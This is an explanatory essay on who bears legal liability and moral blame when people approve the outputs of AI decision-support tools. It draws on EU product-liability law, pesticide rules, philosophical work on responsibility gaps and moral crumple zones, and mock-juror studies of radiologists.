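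The tool's defect must still have contributed to the harm. If the doctor had cleared the X-ray before seeing the AI output and would not have reconsidered even if the tool had marked a tumour, the tool's failure made no difference and the claim against the provider should fail. Records of the doctor's first judgements could support the patient if they show that the doctor usually changes a negative reading when the tool marks a tumour, or the provider if they show that the doctor almost never does.

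The rule is different when the person who decided is also the person hurt. A court can reduce or reject a farmer's claim if the farmer was partly at fault for the injury, for example because they ignored a clear warning. The same applies if someone the farmer is responsible for was partly at fault, which could include a farmhand.

### National laws that are not ready

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Twelve other countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had not reported significant progress. In early December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the Irish government expected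 to meet the deadline.

The delay matters because a directive generally does not create duties between private parties until a country writes it into national law. A patient in a country that has missed the deadline would probably have to sue the provider under the old national law. Judges would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible.

The national laws are also meant to be nearly identical, but some already differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, according to Eversheds Sutherland, which would make it easier for patients there to benefit from the presumptions.

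In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to adapt national fault-based rules to AI. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. National law therefore still governs negligence by doctors, hospitals and farmers. The directive might not have helped much with decision support. According to Berz, its drafters saw no special difficulty where a clinician acts on AI advice. She disagrees, because clinicians often cannot examine how the AI reached that advice.

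### What can an "advisory only" clause do?

Providers often state in their contracts that the output is advisory and that the customer makes the final decision. Such a clause can help a provider in a dispute with the customer who signed it. It can also support the argument that the customer had agreed to check the output, as in the HeartWise case.

A contract term that limits liability has much less effect on an injured patient, who did not sign the contract. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. In the UK, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses only if the term is reasonable.

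The clause can also create problems for the deployer. If the manual requires a full independent reading of every X-ray and the hospital allows 12 seconds, the manual becomes evidence against the hospital. But a provider that advertises 12-second readings will struggle to claim that it expected a full reading each time. The HeartWise brochure is an example of how advertising can undermine a careful licence.

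An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss, and it leaves the patient's rights unchanged. If a court orders a hospital to pay a patient £500,000, and the software provider has agreed to indemnify the hospital for software errors up to £100,000, the hospital must still pay the patient in full and bears at least £400,000 itself. If the provider is insolvent or can show that staff ignored the instructions, the hospital may bear the full £500,000.

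A hospital can also agree to indemnify the provider, promising to reimburse it. An injured patient could then win a claim against the provider under the EU directive while the hospital ends up paying. The directive specifically allows one arrangement of this kind between companies, in which a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into a product agrees not to reclaim compensation from that firm. A buyer should therefore compare the cap on any indemnity with the cost of a serious injury, not with the price of the software.

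### A spray that breaches the label

In a hypothetical case, an American farmer's AI tool recommends 14 fluid ounces of a weedkiller per acre, but the label allows at most 10. The farmer approves the recommendation and sprays on a windy afternoon. Some of the spray drifts onto a neighbour's field and destroys $60,000 worth of tomatoes.

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act prohibits using a registered pesticide in a way inconsistent with its labelling. The farmer has broken this rule, and the tool's recommendation does not excuse the violation. If the tool had recommended 7 ounces, the farmer could generally have followed it, because the Act allows a dose lower than the one on the label unless the label forbids it.

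States do most of the enforcement. Under the federal Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can fine a commercial spraying business for a first violation, but can fine a farmer who sprays their own crop only after a written warning or an earlier citation. Criminal penalties require a knowing violation, so a farmer who never compared the recommendation with the label may avoid them, but not civil liability.

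The software company did not spray anything, so it has not obviously broken the rule on pesticide use, but other rules may apply to it. California, for example, requires people who recommend pesticides for agricultural use to have a licence. A company that sells automated recommendations there would need to know whether this requirement applies to it.

Pesticide drift can be unlawful even when the dose is right. Many labels limit the wind speed for spraying or require a buffer next to sensitive areas. The EPA's Worker Protection Standard forbids spraying in a way that lets the pesticide touch workers or other people, directly or through drift. If the tool had reported a wind speed of 6 miles per hour when the true speed was 16, the farmer would have a better excuse. But a court may still find the farmer negligent, because a reasonable farmer would probably notice a 16-mile-per-hour wind on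 arriving at the field.

The neighbour would claim for the tomatoes under state law, usually for negligence, trespass or nuisance. The breach of the label would be strong evidence of negligence, and in some states it could be enough to prove it. Following the label would not necessarily protect the farmer, because spraying when the wind is blowing towards a neighbour's tomatoes might still be careless.

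The farmer could then try to recover the money from the software company. If the contract validly caps the company's liability at the annual fee of $1,200, the farmer bears at least $58,800. Insurance may cover that amount, but some farm policies exclude pesticide drift or unlawful spraying.

The neighbour has no contract with the software company, so the cap does not apply to a direct claim against it. The neighbour would have to show that the company was careless and that it could foresee farmers following its advice. A case about the weedkiller dicamba suggests that another person's decision to spray does not always protect the company behind the product. In 2022, a federal appeals court upheld a Missouri peach grower's $15 million compensation award against Monsanto and BASF, although other farmers had done the spraying. It ordered a new trial on punitive damages. The case concerned seeds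 and weedkillers, not software, so it is only a loose guide to claims about AI advice.

In the EU, the neighbour's rights against the software company would depend on what the spray had destroyed. If it destroyed a family vegetable garden and the tool was defective, the neighbour could claim under the new directive, and the farmer's failure to read the label would not reduce the company's liability. The directive would not cover a commercial tomato crop.

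Maximum doses are public and easy to program, so a software company would find this error hard to defend. The advice system for Ghanaian farmers described earlier already checks every draft against the permitted doses before an officer sees it. The wind at the edge of a particular field is harder for software to measure, so the farmer still has to check it before spraying.

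## Is it fair to hold the person with the last word responsible?

Liability determines who pays compensation, and a company can be liable for a defective product even if nobody behaved badly. Blame is a moral judgement about a person, and usually requires that the person knew of the error, or could have discovered it with reasonable effort, and could have acted otherwise.

Suppose a reviewer approves the yes-or-no answers of a tool that is right in 99% of cases. She has ten seconds per case and sees the tool's answer but not the image or measurements behind it. She knows that about ten of every 1,000 answers are wrong, but nothing on her screen shows which ten, so she could not have known about any particular error.

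The person with the last word can press an override button, so formally she could have acted otherwise. But that is not much of an alternative if she has no information about the case, because she could only override at random, and 99 of every 100 such overrides would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

She may still deserve blame for something else. If she could have opened the image with one click and had time to look, her ignorance is her own fault. If she realised that the pace made checking impossible and told nobody, she shares responsibility for what followed, though less if she would have lost her job for complaining. A radiologist who has the image and enough time, but clears a scan that shows an obvious tumour, meets both conditions for blame even if the tool cleared it too.

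### Does AI leave a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. Normally, he reasons, an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results of using the machine as described, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from that description.

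A machine that changes its own rules during use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator ordered it. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and therefore faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

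He considers a human check only in a footnote, about software that diagnoses lung cancer. He calls having an expert verify each diagnosis the "trivial solution", but argues that the software exists for places that have no expert and would be unnecessary if one were always available. Screening services have since shown that AI is useful even where there are experts, because it saves work when used alongside radiologists. But a full expert check of every output uses up much of the saving, which tempts organisations to shorten the check until the expert has too little control to deserve the blame.

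The gap is also narrower for most decision support than for the lift. Many medical tools stay fixed between updates, and a hospital can measure their errors in advance. Nobody can foresee which tumours a tool will miss, but the hospital can know that it will miss about 8 in 100. Whoever decides to accept that rate can answer for it, even when nobody deserves blame for a single miss. Similarly, Matthias says of the cancer software that a society that knows a machine's limits and uses it anyway has accepted the risk for the benefits.

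Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call the problem that Matthias described a culpability gap, meaning that nobody deserves blame. They distinguish it from three other gaps. Nobody may be able to explain a decision to the people it affects, officials may be unable to account for it to the public, and the people who build and use a system may not recognise or fulfil their duty to prevent harm. Blaming the woman with ten seconds per case closes none of these gaps. She does not deserve the blame and cannot explain a decision whose basis she never saw.

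Some philosophers believe that AI creates too many responsible people instead of too few, since developers, buyers, managers and users all contribute to the harm. That seems closer to the situation in a hospital, but it leaves open what each of them should answer for.

### Blaming the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

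One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from other readings. Because these wrongly suggested there was plenty of water, the operators switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

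Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming human error. A presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident, but it also found systemic problems and recommended better control rooms. Plant managers had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running. To save money, they had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

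The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects that public attention stopped with them. They could switch off the pumps, but in her view they didn't have enough information or authority to correct the problem. Similarly, the woman who sees only the tool's answer can press the override button but cannot tell when she should.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians' screens had wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. Investigators had also traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame when an accident makes the news immediately. An organisation could therefore treat its staff more fairly by investigating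 before it names anyone.

Elish studied a few famous accidents, so her work cannot show how often blame is misplaced. Her paper opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. At the time, it was unclear whether the backup driver would face charges, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors never charged Uber. That looks like a moral crumple zone, since the company had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. But federal investigators also found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she deserved part of the blame.

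### What makes human control meaningful?

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for its effects.

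In decision support, the system includes the person who approves the output. Suppose a patient in a waiting room suddenly turns pale, which is a good reason to move him up the queue. If the software has no data on his colour and the nurse has no time to look at him, the system cannot respond to that reason and fails the tracking condition, even if she can override the ranking. An organisation can test this by adding such cases to a simulation and counting how often the ranking changes.

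The person who satisfies the tracing condition is not necessarily the one who makes the final decision. It could be a manager who tested the tool, knows its error rate and chose the threshold. Holding the manager responsible avoids blaming a powerless approver, but it can also place responsibility far from the people affected. A patient who wants to know why nobody noticed his condition may never find out that this manager exists.

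### Someone to question

Defenders of professional responsibility want a named person to answer for each decision. Patients can ask a radiologist why she cleared an X-ray, and a radiologist who expects that question has a reason to look carefully.

Some evidence suggests that expecting to be held to account helps. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of commission and omission than people who had to account only for a separate tracking task or for nothing. In the hiring experiment described earlier, a reminder of responsibility did not help. Having to justify one's accuracy may work better than being told that the decision is one's own. Organisations should hold people to account for accuracy and not just for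 speed.

Jovchevski and colleagues call a person who follows a tool negligent if they didn't check evidence within reach, and deferential if they saw contrary evidence and followed the tool anyway. They count evidence as within reach only if someone with the right training could recognise it with reasonable effort. Errors caused by an unreasonable workload fit neither category, so the woman with ten seconds per case is neither negligent nor deferential.

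They object mainly to deference to the tool. Someone whose job is to judge a case owes the affected person reasons about that case, and "the tool is usually right" is not enough when life or health is at stake. They consider a deferential error more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system, because the person was included to exercise judgement.

But patients also want the right diagnosis, and following a much more accurate tool is often the best way to get it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational in such cases, particularly if people cannot verify the output themselves. One of their examples suggests that a better test for blame is whether the person had a specific reason to doubt the tool in the case at hand. A loan officer thinks an applicant is creditworthy, but the tool calls her high-risk. He knows that its data include too few people with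 irregular earnings like hers, yet he follows it because it has usually been accurate. He is at fault because the tool's average accuracy did not show that it was reliable for applicants like her.

Their use of Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment is less convincing. They count a pathologist's switch to the AI's answer as biased deference when it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but not when it corrected an error. The pathologists could not know at the time which switches would turn out well, so judging them by the outcome relies on the same hindsight that makes blame unfair.

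Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that debates about human oversight focus too much on whether a professional, such as a doctor or caseworker, judges well. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. Ji writes mainly about decisions that shape the course of a life, so the argument applies more directly to a loan or a university place than to a chest X-ray.

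The case for a named decider has a weakness. When an applicant questions a loan officer about a refusal, someone else has already chosen which data count as evidence of creditworthiness. The officer can explain the refusal but cannot change that choice. Having a name to contact does little for the applicant unless the officer can reopen the case and pass complaints about the criteria to whoever set them.

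### How do mock jurors assign blame?

The best-known experiment on how people assign blame in practice, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions, one without AI and four with it. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

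| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned its false omission rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

An AI tool that agreed with the radiologist helped her defence slightly, but one that contradicted her hurt it much more. By these figures, if the AI flags more than about a quarter of the bleeds she misses, each miss will on average bring her more blame than it would without AI. She should miss fewer bleeds with a good tool, though, so her total risk may still fall.

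The jurors' reaction has some logic. A correct alert gave the radiologist a reason to look again, which made the error easier to discover. The strength of that reason depends on how often the tool's alerts are right. If 97 of 100 alerts are false, dismissing one after a careful look is normal work. Jurors who know only that the AI was right this time cannot take its rate of false alerts into account.

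Telling jurors about the tool's errors made them more sympathetic to the radiologist, which lead author Michael Bernstein attributes to people otherwise assuming that AI is always right. But an error rate can also mislead jurors. The false omission rate is the share of the tool's negative results that are wrong, and it is low whenever the problem is rare. Suppose 2% of scans show a bleed, and a poor tool finds only half of the bleeds and correctly clears 90% of the other scans. Only 1.1% of its negative results are wrong, so a juror who hears that figure may think that trusting the tool was reasonable, even though it misses half of the bleeds. Courts should therefore also hear the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of bleeds it finds.

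How the radiologist works also matters. In a March 2026 study in *Nature Health*, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a similar case in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after. If the two groups were about the same size, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

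The radiologist made the same wrong decision in both versions, and in the second she had two chances to see the bleed. Jurors may have valued the evidence that she formed her own view, but the study did not examine their reasons. It also did not test a case in which the AI missed the bleed. If a hospital adopted double reading only for legal protection, its radiologists might hurry through both readings instead of doing one carefully.

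### Following advice and following standard care

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, separated the effect of following AI advice from that of following standard care. They asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a fictional doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a cancer patient. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

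| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings. The comparisons between groups show that it should be 6.07.)

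Among the Americans, support from the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. A standard dose rated 0.29 points higher than a non-standard one, both when the AI had recommended the dose and when it had not. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier survey of 2,000 American adults, also found that both factors reduced judged liability. All the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so most groups leaned towards accepting the doctor's decision even though the patient had suffered harm.

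Tacconelli and colleagues found that when the AI recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it received statistically equivalent ratings. But their test treated any difference below half a standard deviation (about 0.8 points for the Americans) as equivalent. That is more than the 0.71 points by which Americans marked down a doctor who rejected standard advice. The result therefore rules out a large penalty for following unusual advice, but not a modest one.

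These studies measured the opinions of individuals who had read a short text. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury.

### Does the fear of blame make people follow the tool?

The mock-jury results give radiologists a reason to act on alerts they believe are false. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety. Suppose a radiologist doubts 100 alerts, of which two are right. If she orders a further scan for all 100 patients, she avoids blame for two misses, and 98 patients have a scan they did not need. That may be worthwhile for a deadly disease, but the risk of blame would push her to order the scans even if only one alert in 1,000 were right.

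Whether professionals behave like this is less certain. The pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays several times, with AI results that were deliberately wrong for 12 of the X-rays. Before some sessions, the researchers said they would keep the AI results on file, and before another they said they would delete them. The wrong results misled the radiologists either way, but somewhat less when they expected the results to be deleted. This suggests that a lasting record of disagreement adds pressure to conform, although six radiologists is a very small sample.

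Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict behaviour but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. They also describe American physicians who fear that a prescription-monitoring system will mark them as overprescribers if they depart from its recommendations. These people are protecting themselves, so training them to distrust the tool would not change their behaviour.

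Blame can encourage people either to check a tool's advice or to obey it, depending on which errors they are blamed for. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, people had to account for their accuracy, so both needless actions and missed problems counted against them. A hospital that investigates only ignored alerts teaches staff to follow every alert. It could also review samples of accepted alerts and of scans the tool cleared, and judge staff by what they could see at the time.

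Jurors blamed the radiologist least when the AI had made the same mistake and the jurors knew its false omission rate. If radiologists come to rely on that defence, they will have less reason to search the scans that the AI cleared, where they are the only safeguard.

### Dividing responsibility by control

An organisation can ask which choices let an error through, instead of holding the last person responsible for all of it. Suppose the tool that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and the person approving the cases can now open the image. In tests with known errors, staff correct two of the ten when they have ten seconds per case and six when they have a minute. If she approves everything without looking, all ten errors get through.

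| Errors | Why they got through | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | People would miss them even with a minute | The provider, and whoever chose the tool and its threshold |
| 4 | Ten seconds was too short | Whoever set the pace and staffing |
| 2 | She did not look | The person who approved the output |

If she uses her ten seconds properly, she will prevent her own two errors but not the other eight. Blaming her for all ten would punish her for eight she could not have prevented, and would give the people who could prevent them no reason to act.

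Responsibility can be divided this way across a series of cases, but not always in a single case. A patient may learn that a longer check would have caught four of the eight remaining errors, but not whether his was one of them. The numbers are also based on average staff, and a new employee might have needed more time. They are more useful for deciding who must change something than for measuring one person's guilt.

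Sharing responsibility can also dilute it. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that each can blame someone else. But moral responsibility, unlike compensation, does not have to add up to 100%. A manager who sets an impossible pace is fully responsible for that choice, even if the provider also hid a flaw in the tool. Naming one person in advance as responsible for the threshold, another for staffing and another for the time per case would make it harder for them to blame one another.

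Radiologists disagree about whether to share legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Neither answer includes the hospital, which usually controls how much time the radiologist has.

Other proposals would change what the people in control have to do beforehand. Elish questions certifying technology separately from its operator. Under American aviation rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failure after the handover looks like the pilot's fault. For decision support, her argument would mean testing the tool together with its users while they work at their normal pace.

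Jovchevski and colleagues want designers to add prompts that make users reflect, and "defeaters", which signal that a particular output may be unreliable. This gives the provider more responsibility for over-reliance, but they propose it only for tasks without tight time limits, so it would do little for someone with ten seconds per case.

Society can also spread the cost of accidents through insurance or taxes, as Matthias notes it already does when nobody is at fault. This compensates injured people without the need to blame anyone, but it does not give them an explanation of the decision. An organisation that pays the same premium whatever its error rate also has no financial reason to slow the work down.

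Imposing duties on the people who control working conditions addresses the cause more directly, but it costs money. For every 1,000 cases, giving the woman a minute per case instead of ten seconds would prevent four errors and add almost 14 hours of work. A manager might reasonably decide that those hours would do more good elsewhere. The manager should then be the one to explain that decision to the people harmed by the four errors.
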